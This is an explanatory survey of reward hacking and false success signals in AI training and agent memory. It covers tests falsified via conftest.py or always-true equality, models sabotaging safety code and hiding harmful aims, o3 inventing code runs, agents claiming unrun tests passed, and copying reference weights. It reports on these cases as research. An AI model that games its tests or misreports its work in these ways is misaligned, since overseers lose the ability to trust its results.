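Two related tricks let the tests run but falsify the result. A program can return an object whose equality check always returns true, so it matches any expected value. Or the model can write a file called conftest.py, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically, and use it to change every result to "passed".

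### Anthropic's production study

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined what else a model learns when training rewards these three tricks. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

The researchers began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They told it about the tricks either by continuing its training on synthetic documents, which were invented articles and posts describing the tricks, or by putting hints in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each task. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, favouring tasks where they knew at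 least one trick would work.

The model came to use the tricks on nearly every attempt. As hacking increased sharply, its scores on a set of misalignment tests also rose, although the training had never rewarded the behaviour those tests measured. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about harmful aims and how to hide them behind a friendly answer. On a coding job for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with people who described malicious plans.

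Ordinary safety training only partly repaired this. Anthropic trained the model on prompts that resembled normal chats, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model then behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

Three remedies did better. When the researchers prevented the model from hacking, the wider misalignment did not appear. More varied safety training, with agent tasks as well as chats, also helped. The easiest remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed. This one-line change to the system prompt cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts.

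### Why permission changes what the model learns

The model writes the same early exit and receives the same false reward whether or not the prompt permits it; only the surrounding text differs. A pretrained model has learned from many texts about cheating and the sort of characters who cheat. If it exits early in a context where that counts as cheating, training reinforces cheating and may also reinforce other behaviour associated with cheats. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt says that only passing matters, the early exit follows instructions, so rewarding it does little to reinforce a cheating character.

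A side result from Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fits this account. They varied a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version during training. With a high penalty, the model often wrote reasoning that seemed to tackle the problem honestly, then hacked anyway. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment elsewhere. Basic GRPO would reinforce open reasoning about cheating as much as the cheat itself. However, they compared only a few runs and don't claim to have shown the cause.

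A more mundane explanation is that the model ties the hack to the particular prompt and stops hacking when the prompt is removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. That is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the wording matters. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on hacked solutions to coding tasks. When the training prompts included instructions that encouraged hacking, the model later produced more correct solutions and fewer hacks than when it was trained without them. Four unrelated instructions worked much less well.

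That experiment had the model copy a fixed set of solutions. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, so permission to hack also changes the training data. Golechha and colleagues found that models with a prompt encouraging hacks learned them soonest. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in this setting, and that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Permission doesn't correct the false record. It limits what the model infers from the false reward, but the model still gets no practice at solving the problem.

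### Was the result built in?

Critics can point out that the researchers deliberately supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks would work. If the result depends on both, it may have little bearing on ordinary training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues controlled for the knowledge they supplied. The synthetic documents alone did not raise the misalignment scores, which rose only after the model learned to hack. The effect also appeared when the model was given hints in the prompt instead of documents. Golechha and colleagues add that descriptions of reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training data, and may already be there.

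The choice of tasks looks less artificial given what other developers have found in their own training software. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one training run, although they had audited the tasks before it started. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks. One public collection showed models the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct repair in the project's version history.

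*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often such faults occurred before its developers installed defences. Depending on the setting, agents read the version history in 4.6–20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4–19.4%. In 2.5% of cases the grader applied the official repair itself before running the tests, so the agent got credit, without cheating, for a repair it had not made. After early experiments for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) showed a tendency to hack, its developers used a dedicated "hack agent" to find weaknesses and kept fixing them until it found no more.

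Three groups published related experiments in 2026. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the study with open models and tasks. Jose and Stastny, in *Shallow Beliefs*, built their own small training environment. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, let their models discover the tricks themselves.

| Experiment | Models | Source of the tricks | Hacking | Wider misalignment | Effect of permission |
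|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | All models with hints, only Olmo with documents alone | Some, but uneven across tests and runs | Unclear |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, in some runs after documents approving of hacking | Close to 100% | Clear increase | Prevented the increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | The models' own exploration | Frequent | Almost none | They tested only a ban |

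Jose and Stastny gave 103 programming problems deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. A model could pass by exiting before the assertions or by copying the expected answers into its program. Misalignment rose when hacking did, then stayed flat once every attempt was a hack, as one would expect from GRPO. With a permission prompt, the hacking models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

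They also tried giving the model permission to hack before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents which said that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, but this stated opinion poorly predicted how training on hacks would affect it. After it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run against 0.25 to 0.36.

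Golechha and colleagues found a much weaker effect than Anthropic did. The misalignment rate, averaged over several tests, reached 12.8% in one of their worst runs. Most of that came from a single test in which the model, acting as an office assistant, could frame a colleague for misconduct to increase its own influence. It did so in 65% of trials. Some of the gap may come from grading. The original graders had counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so the replication used a stricter grader. In the replication, the documents alone did raise misalignment in two of the four models, which weakens Anthropic's control.

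Yudelson and Ivanov's result is the hardest to reconcile with the original. Their models found many exploits without being told about any. The researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere, but every test was a command that signalled success with exit code 0. GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the program that runs such commands, with a dummy that always returned 0. It often wrote "let's cheat" before a hack. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. A prompt calling hacking profoundly unsafe reduced the hacking for a while, but the models then resumed it and still showed no wider misalignment.

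The choice of models is unlikely to explain this, because both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that documents and hints may teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation, while a model that finds many tricks on its own may learn only a set of techniques. Their training may also have been too weak. The objection about supplied knowledge therefore does little to undermine the hacking result, since models also hack without that knowledge, but it considerably weakens the claim that hacking by itself makes a model broadly misaligned.

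### Claims of work not done

A model can also report a test or calculation that it never ran. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, describes an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that often told users it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside the chat and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, it tended to defend them by inventing more details.

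Transluce suggested that rewarding only final answers could encourage this. Suppose o3 can't run the code a question calls for, but guesses the output correctly one time in ten. A grader that checks only the answer gives guesses 0.1 points on average and gives an honest "I can't run this" zero. Adding the story about the laptop doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't discourage it. Halstead and Westover make a similar argument about o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have carried out a long algorithm exactly as instructed when it had not. In their view, a grader who sees only the output will reward a convincing claim to have done the work.

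This remains a hypothesis. Transluce did not have access to o3's training, and a proper test would compare two models that differ only in the information given to the grader. Imitation could produce the same claims, since people who write about running code usually have a computer to run it on. Transluce also noted that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had got a result, it may have had to invent an explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test log earned no reward, so a model can make up a run even when the score gives it no incentive to.

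Coding agents use tools, so researchers can compare an agent's statements with what it ran. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did this for about 8,600 real sessions in 2026. It counts a statement as "overselling" if it would make a reasonable user think the work was more complete or better verified than the session record supports. One example is "All tests pass" when the agent never ran the tests. The statement still counts if the agent later corrects it, but reporting that something could not be checked is not overselling.

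A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions, and a second model argued against each verdict of severe overselling. Severe cases either had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or were flagrant, such as a made-up test result.

| Source of sessions | Sessions judged for overselling | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 4,788 | 1.8% (about 86) |
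| Transluce's own coding work | 3,627 | 0.1% (about 4) |

In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken. All sixteen questions returned an empty answer. After each one, the agent reasoned that the user had picked a particular option. It then saved these "decisions" in a file for other agents to follow, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

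In a milder case, an agent added a link to a website's menu, published the change and listed the link under "Verified working", although the menu was behind a login page and the agent could not have seen it. The judge did not count this as severe because the agent had good reason to think the link was there and the user could easily check.

The two collections differ in their users, tasks and models, so the gap between 1.8% and 0.1% has no obvious single cause. Transluce also warns against using the data to rank models. The researchers worked hardest to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so they may have missed some real ones.

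Developers now publish their own figures. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported how honestly its models summarise their coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are not comparable with Transluce's count of severe cases in everyday use. The card also covers 886 sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model's recurring faults included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

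If rewarding answers alone is part of the cause, rewarding accurate reports should help. In a training task from *Signed RL Environments* (2026), an agent has to change one file and write a short report giving the last test command it ran and whether it passed. The scoring software keeps its own signed record of every command, with the exit code and output. A report of a test run that never happened scores 0, even if the code is correct.

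### A training run that never took place

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a case in which the skipped work was the training of a model. In one task from RE-Bench, its collection of AI research problems, an agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and must make the script run faster. The new script must produce nearly the same weights as the original. The scoring program checks this by comparing the weights with those of an already fine-tuned reference model, which is stored where the agent can access it.

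The fastest solution is to copy the reference weights into the output folder. The weights then match exactly, and the log shows a training script that finished in little more than the time it takes to copy a file, although no training took place. The comparison shows only that the right numbers are in the folder, just as a matching output on a GPU may be an old answer left in memory. Changing the training data after the agent submits its script, and computing new reference weights from that data, would expose the copy.

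METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether clearer instructions would stop o3 from planning such shortcuts on this task, trying four additions to the prompt with 20 runs each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or telling it not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to hack. When told that the work would help scientists with real-world research, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. It may have recognised that the story was contrived.

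Misunderstanding explains little of this cheating. After o3 had planned a similar cheat on a GPU kernel task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. It also did not learn to cheat from METR's scores, because it was not trained on them. METR takes the behaviour as a sign that cheating had been rewarded earlier, in similar training tasks. Models cheated in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a larger set of METR's software tasks where they usually could not see the whole scoring function.

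A newer model found a different way to fake a faster training run. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a function that the timer did not cover and moved all the relevant computation into it. The timed part of the program then only had to look up a stored result. Here the computation did take place, so a check for copied weights would have found nothing.

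## Agents that save a wrong verdict in memory

Some agents improve without any change to their language model's weights. After a task, the agent writes a lesson or saves useful code to a file, which it reads before starting work in later sessions. Reflexion (2023), an early system of this kind, has the model write a reflection on a failed attempt and read it before trying again. ReasoningBank (2025) draws more general lessons from successes and failures, and looks up the most relevant ones for each new task.

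Here the update has two parts. A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded, and then the model writes down what to learn from it. A false verdict can produce a false lesson, but so can a true verdict if the model misunderstands why the attempt went well or badly. In later sessions, the model treats the lesson as established.

### A success detector built from sixteen attempts

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Luma AI had language models teach themselves to control robot arms, mostly in simulation. The model writes a control program, runs it, and revises it based on what went wrong. It also keeps a library of code and notes from one task to the next. Normally a separate judge runs the finished program from starting positions the model has never seen, and ignores any success the program reports. In a setting called self-exploration, however, the model gets no instructions and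 no judge. It makes up its own practice tasks and has to build its own way to check whether it completed them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 saved a wrong verdict in memory in three runs with the same set-up. In the first session of one run, it built a detector to check whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the detector on sixteen episodes, three of which were failures where the object had not moved.

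The detector therefore had no example of a failure in which the robot moves the object to the wrong place. A rule that counted any movement as success would have sorted all sixteen episodes correctly. Three failures are also too few to show the range of things that can go wrong. If half of all failures leave the object where it was, three failures picked at random will all be of that kind one time in eight.

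The detector labeled 699 later rollouts as successes, and 91% of those labels were wrong. A detector can go from a perfect record to one this bad without changing, because successes may be common in the calibration set and rare afterwards. Suppose a detector accepts every success and half of the failures. If 80% of attempts succeed, about 11% of the accepted attempts are failures, but if only 5% succeed, about 90% of them are.

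The program also stopped trying once the detector reported success, and 637 rollouts ended this way without another grasp. Trying again would often have been the right response, since failed grasps are a common problem in SEAR. In one set of simulated tasks, where programs recorded how far the gripper had closed, it had closed on air in 78% of failed episodes and 18% of successful ones. Among Opus 5's programs for those tasks, checking the grip and retrying were two of the behaviors most strongly associated with success.

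The agent then saved the verdict in memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session of that run. As with the robot in the shower, more practice could not expose the mistake, because the same detector scored the practice. Deliberately putting an object in the wrong place would probably have revealed the fault before the agent saved anything.

The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for the two runs without that detector. Wang and colleagues trace the chain of events closely, but the size of the damage is uncertain because only one run had the detector and only two did not. The three scores match the average and spread they report for Opus 5 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of 160 household tasks. Some of the gap could be ordinary variation, because two other models' runs on those tasks varied almost as much, with standard deviations of 9.0 and 8.9 points compared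 with Opus 5's 9.5.

Another run in the same project collapsed for a different reason. Three Opus 5 runs on a harder set of tasks scored 26.7%, 34.1% and 0.5%. The simulated gripper had an offset along the wrong axis, which the agent discovered in the two better runs but not in the third. When the researchers corrected the offset and repeated the third run, it scored 25.0%. Repeating the 4.6% run with a working detector would likewise show how much of its low score came from the false verdicts.

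People can also accept misleading signs of success. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and rewarding the behaviour they preferred. A hand that was meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it were holding the ball, and the raters approved. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The hand exploited the raters' mistake because training reinforced whatever they approved of. Opus 5 drew a bad conclusion from a few examples and then relied on it, without any such incentive.

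### Ten successes in a row

Wang and colleagues also had three models practise on a real table with two robot arms. An evaluator separate from the agents judged each attempt from images taken before and after it. Nobody tidied the table between attempts, so each agent also had to learn to reset the scene, which meant it chose its own starting positions.

On four of the five tasks, practice ended after ten successes in a row or after 12 hours. An operator then set up ten new scenes and ran the finished program once on each. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, four by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and two by Opus 5.

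| Model and task | Successes in practice | Score on the operator's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, putting a banana in a bowl | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Fable 5.1, pushing a T-shaped block onto its outline | 26 of 29 | 100% |
| Fable 5.1, standing cups upright | 14 of 19 | 70% |
| Fable 5.1, spelling a word with lettered cubes | 11 of 18 | 40% |
| Opus 5, putting a banana in a bowl | 13 of 14 | 80% |
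| Opus 5, standing cups upright | 68 of 105 | 40% |

Only one of the six runs then succeeded in all ten scenes. These runs averaged 67% on the operator's scenes, compared with 38% for the six that ran out of time, so the streak was somewhat informative. But it measured performance on scenes the agents had arranged themselves.

Fable 5.1's cup program picks up a cup by pinching its rim through the opening, which works only if the opening faces one of the arms. Its own resets always left the cups that way. Once, a dropped cup came to rest facing away from both arms, and the robot refused 14 resets in a row. Refused resets did not count against the streak, so the agent carried on without solving the problem and finished with more than seven hours left. In the three of the operator's scenes that it failed, the program refused to move the robot at all.

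In the spelling task, Fable 5.1 scrambled the cubes after each attempt but never left a needed letter more than 0.48 metres from an arm, and it kept the middle of the table almost clear. Two of the operator's scenes had a needed letter farther away, and eight had blocks in the middle.

Luck may also have contributed to Opus 5's streak with the cups. Before the final ten successes, it had succeeded in 58 of 95 scored attempts, or 61%. An agent with a constant 61% success rate would have about a one-in-four chance of getting ten in a row somewhere in 105 attempts. The scene had also changed. The robot knocked a cup off the table in the third hour, and every later attempt, including the streak, used only the two remaining cups.

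### Limits that nobody tested again

In the earlier example of three strategies, a false failure did less harm than a false success. But a false or outdated failure can still be harmful if the agent turns it into a permanent rule.

Wang and colleagues examined 116 cases in which an agent failed or only partly succeeded on the operator's scenes. None of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases, what stopped the robot was a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident in practice. (The count mixes whole attempts with single block placements.)

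Fable 5.1, for instance, set the arm's reach at 0.49 metres, which assumed a vertical gripper. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres. The agent also had a routine for straightening crooked letters, which turned a letter the wrong way the only time it ran in practice. The agent switched it off for good, and the final program left a crooked letter in two of the test scenes.

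Opus 5 kept a rule even after correcting the mistake behind it. While it was learning to push the T-shaped block, the block appeared to spin by up to 171 degrees from a single push, so Opus 5 shortened its pushes to 35 millimetres. Some of the angle readings were wrong, and so was its model of how the tool touched the block. A few hours later it corrected the model but never lengthened the pushes. In the test, the program sometimes stopped with the block still 80 to 170 degrees from the correct angle.

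An agent with no assigned task corrected a mistake of this kind. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island and each agent's conversation reset every hour, so only the agent's files carried over. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock. It later tried again at a greater height, and the rock stayed in place. The agent then used the rock as a step and soon found that throwing it produced new building blocks.

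Because the memories are text, researchers can test what a note does by deleting it. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower they could in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than newcomers. An agent got worse at a goal after losing its notes on the technique that goal required, but improved after losing a false belief it had picked up on the island.

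### True results, false lessons

A verifier that is always right would not prevent every false lesson. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank and a similar system, Agent Workflow Memory, on web browser tasks. They based the lessons on the benchmark's own result for every task instead of grades from a language model, to keep noisy grading out of the experiment.

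Some tasks required the agent to find the distance between two places on a map website. When the site did not load in time, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. Occasionally the estimate was close enough by luck that the task was correctly recorded as a success, and the agent saved the formula as a good method. The earlier it saved the formula, the more often it used it in later tasks.

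The agent misread failures too. On a shopping website, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that might help. The expected answer was a product, such as a mouth guard, but the agent advised seeing a dentist or doctor. When it learned that it had failed, it noted that it should gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance. It also kept saving advice to use APIs, although it could only operate a browser, and to ask the user for confirmation, although no user was there to reply. Asking for confirmation could leave the agent waiting until its time ran out.

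Agents that don't know whether an attempt succeeded can mistake a failure for a success. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned only from failed attempts, without being told that the attempts had failed. Reviewers then compared the saved lessons with what had happened in the attempts. Depending on the model, memory system and tasks, 19.7% to 43.8% of the reviewed memory updates credited a step that had contributed to the failure.

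In one example, the agent had to find a statue in a text-based house and look at it under a desk lamp. It used 20 of its 30 steps searching ten drawers. It then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and was still searching for the lamp when its steps ran out. In the lesson it wrote afterward, the agent praised the search for having "successfully located the target statue" and advised finishing every container of one type before trying another. An agent that followed this advice would again waste most of its steps on drawers.

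When Zhao and colleagues removed the false lessons and kept only those they had verified by hand, agents did somewhat better on a second try at the tasks the lessons came from. In four of five set-ups, however, they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. The lessons were correct but too closely tied to the details of one task. Lessons from successful attempts carried over better, probably because they contained a complete sequence of steps that worked.

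### One failure against hundreds of successes

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measures how much a single chance result can influence a later decision. Each of its 256 invented situations had a routine job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

In the main test, the latest run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, following a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. One more failure should hardly matter, since if the better tool had succeeded in 261 of 300 earlier runs, the failure would lower its success rate from 87.0% to 86.7%.

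The table gives the share of sessions that chose the worse tool, averaged over 11 models.

| What the session read from memory | Better tool had just failed | Better tool had just succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A lesson written after a failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The failure alone changed almost nothing. When the model saw the failure and an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson, it still chose the better tool 99.6% of the time. The lesson made the wrong choice far more common, but only when the model also read that the tool had just failed. The lesson added no evidence, since the model already had the log and the latest result. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a run, and the model applied this in the next session to its first choice in a new run.

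Switching can be reasonable, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points when that was possible given the log. It was about 4 points when failures were described in the log as independent of one another, which made switching clearly an error.

After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's failure lessons mentioned the worse tool, though not necessarily to recommend it. One of the model's lessons attributed the failure to "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

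Nakayashiki also tested the reverse case, in which the worse tool had succeeded by luck. The saved lesson made almost no difference. The agent chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.3% of the time with an irrelevant fact instead. The haversine formula spread after lucky successes, but the web agent had no log of hundreds of earlier attempts to compare them with.

Changing the writing instructions reduced the harm. One version told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, which lowered the figure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, which lowered it to 3.1%.

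In these experiments the recorded outcomes were always correct. Many memory systems have to grade their own attempts, which adds another source of error. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Asadolahi and colleagues in which agents gave inflated rewards to wrong episodes in memory and then reused those episodes.

### When saved experience helps

Studies of memory systems usually report a single run, which makes it hard to tell whether the memory helped or the run was lucky. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The two memory systems increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks that used the software-development site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. One early lesson can lead two otherwise identical agents to behave differently, as happened with the haversine formula.

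The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks, by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the rate fell 4.5 points below that of an agent without memory. The usual order begins with tasks the agent solves about 75% of the time and moves on to ones it solves less than 40% of the time, so the first lessons tend to come from successes. The agent recovered 31% of the loss when the researchers gave the model details of how each task was graded, which actions had failed and what the browser allowed.

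The SEAR experiments found larger benefits and also controlled for luck. Agents with an inherited library had the same time per task as agents that started each task with nothing, and the researchers repeated most runs three times. Across 1,510 combinations of model and task, an agent with a library was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to beat earlier scores than an ordinary rerun was. The gains were largest, averaging 12 points, for models that scored between 30% and 80% without a library. Models above 80% gained 0.9 points because they had little left to learn, and models below 30% gained 3 points because they rarely reused what they had saved.

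A single good routine could make a large difference. One task was to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, the model Kimi K3 wrote a program that lowered the gripper's fingers onto the top of the banana, and the program failed all ten tests. With a library, the model reused a routine from an earlier banana task. The routine found the banana's long axis and pinched across it, and the model passed all ten tests.

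GPT-5.6 Sol's performance depended heavily on what the library contained. On the hardest simulated tasks, it scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with one from Kimi K3, and 60.6% with one from Opus 5. Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether the robot had a good grip. In the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, Sol kept adjusting numbers saved from earlier tasks after they had stopped working on the new one.

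Even a good collection of lessons may need pruning. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that only ever added lessons improved at first, then declined until it did worse than an agent with no memory. The paper's system makes several attempts at each task and looks for the decisions that separated good attempts from bad ones. A language model also flags attempts that succeeded for the wrong reasons, like the one that put the haversine formula in memory. New lessons can replace old ones or limit when they apply. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system raised success on WebArena from 64.2% to 72.9%, while ReasoningBank reached 64.4%.

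However, agents do not always use what they have saved. Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the text of an agent's lessons with meaningless symbols, and the agent's success rate did not consistently fall. An agent that ignores its lessons is neither helped by the good ones nor harmed by the false ones.

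## Models trained on their own grading

Some of the agents with written memory had to grade their own attempts before saving a lesson. Developers can also use such grades as the reward for training a model's weights. They don't need an answer key or a test suite, so they can train the model on questions whose answers nobody knows. The grader is the model itself or another language model, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

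### Voting on the right answer

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced a simple version. The model answers a question many times, and the software treats the most common final answer as correct. Each attempt that gave this answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method is called "test-time" because it was originally used to train a model on the same questions it had to answer, without an answer key.

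Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model solves a maths problem in 40% of attempts and spreads the other 60% over a dozen mistakes, the right answer wins the vote and training makes it more common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which the majority answer of 64 samples was right on 66.4% of problems before this kind of training and 85.2% after it.

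On another problem, 60% of the samples might give the same wrong answer, 35% the right one and 5% something else. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so under GRPO each wrong majority answer gets an advantage of +0.82. Each right answer gets −1.22, the same as a nonsensical answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training fully on one vote would multiply the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor. Real updates raise the odds by less. The table assumes each round doubles them.

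| Round | Logged reward (share of samples giving the wrong majority answer) | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 96.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.8% |

In the log, the model appears to be steadily mastering the problem. Once every sample gives the same wrong answer, voting can no longer correct the error, just as a group full of faked results could not. He et al. prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, provided that answer keeps winning and each update increases its share.

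Taking more samples does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from having too few samples to reveal the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. With 15 samples, the right answer wins by luck in about 21% of votes, but with 63 samples it wins in about 5%. Their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. They don't try to correct a decisive wrong majority, because without outside evidence it looks the same as a decisive right one.

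### One answer for every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared voting with ordinary training on an answer key. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At its best, the self-trained model scored about twice as high as the original on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the answer key. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the answer-key model's final score.

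In training on DAPO, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the logged reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Voting fully rewards this strategy because the model's answers to each problem always agree. The log then records problems as solved when the model has not tried to solve them. Training on an easier dataset for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

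Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174).
- They took all the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training was then stable and did about as well as with continually updated votes. Fixed labels don't reward a model for starting to give the same answer everywhere.
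- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without an answer key by the size of the majority. The model kept improving through three passes and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with the key.

Later studies found the method less dependable. He et al. tested voting and four rewards based on a model's confidence, and nearly all the settings they tried eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. One confidence reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Two others averaged uncertainty over the words, and the model learned to pad its answers with repetition.

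The starting model also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that voting improved only models specialised in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Voting did help a small Llama model after the researchers had trained it on worked reasoning, and it helped more if they had also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect.

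Collapse is less likely with a small set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw none when they trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model settled on one answer for each problem, and after that it learned almost nothing more from the reward. They suggest that the steady supply of new problems in a large set keeps pushing the model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

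### When wrong votes cancel out

An average score can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks three models' performance on each problem during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mainly made them more consistent on these. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7%.

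The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse on the largest share of problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark (53.8%, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B). But its average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so either many of the declines were partial or the average comes from an earlier point in training.

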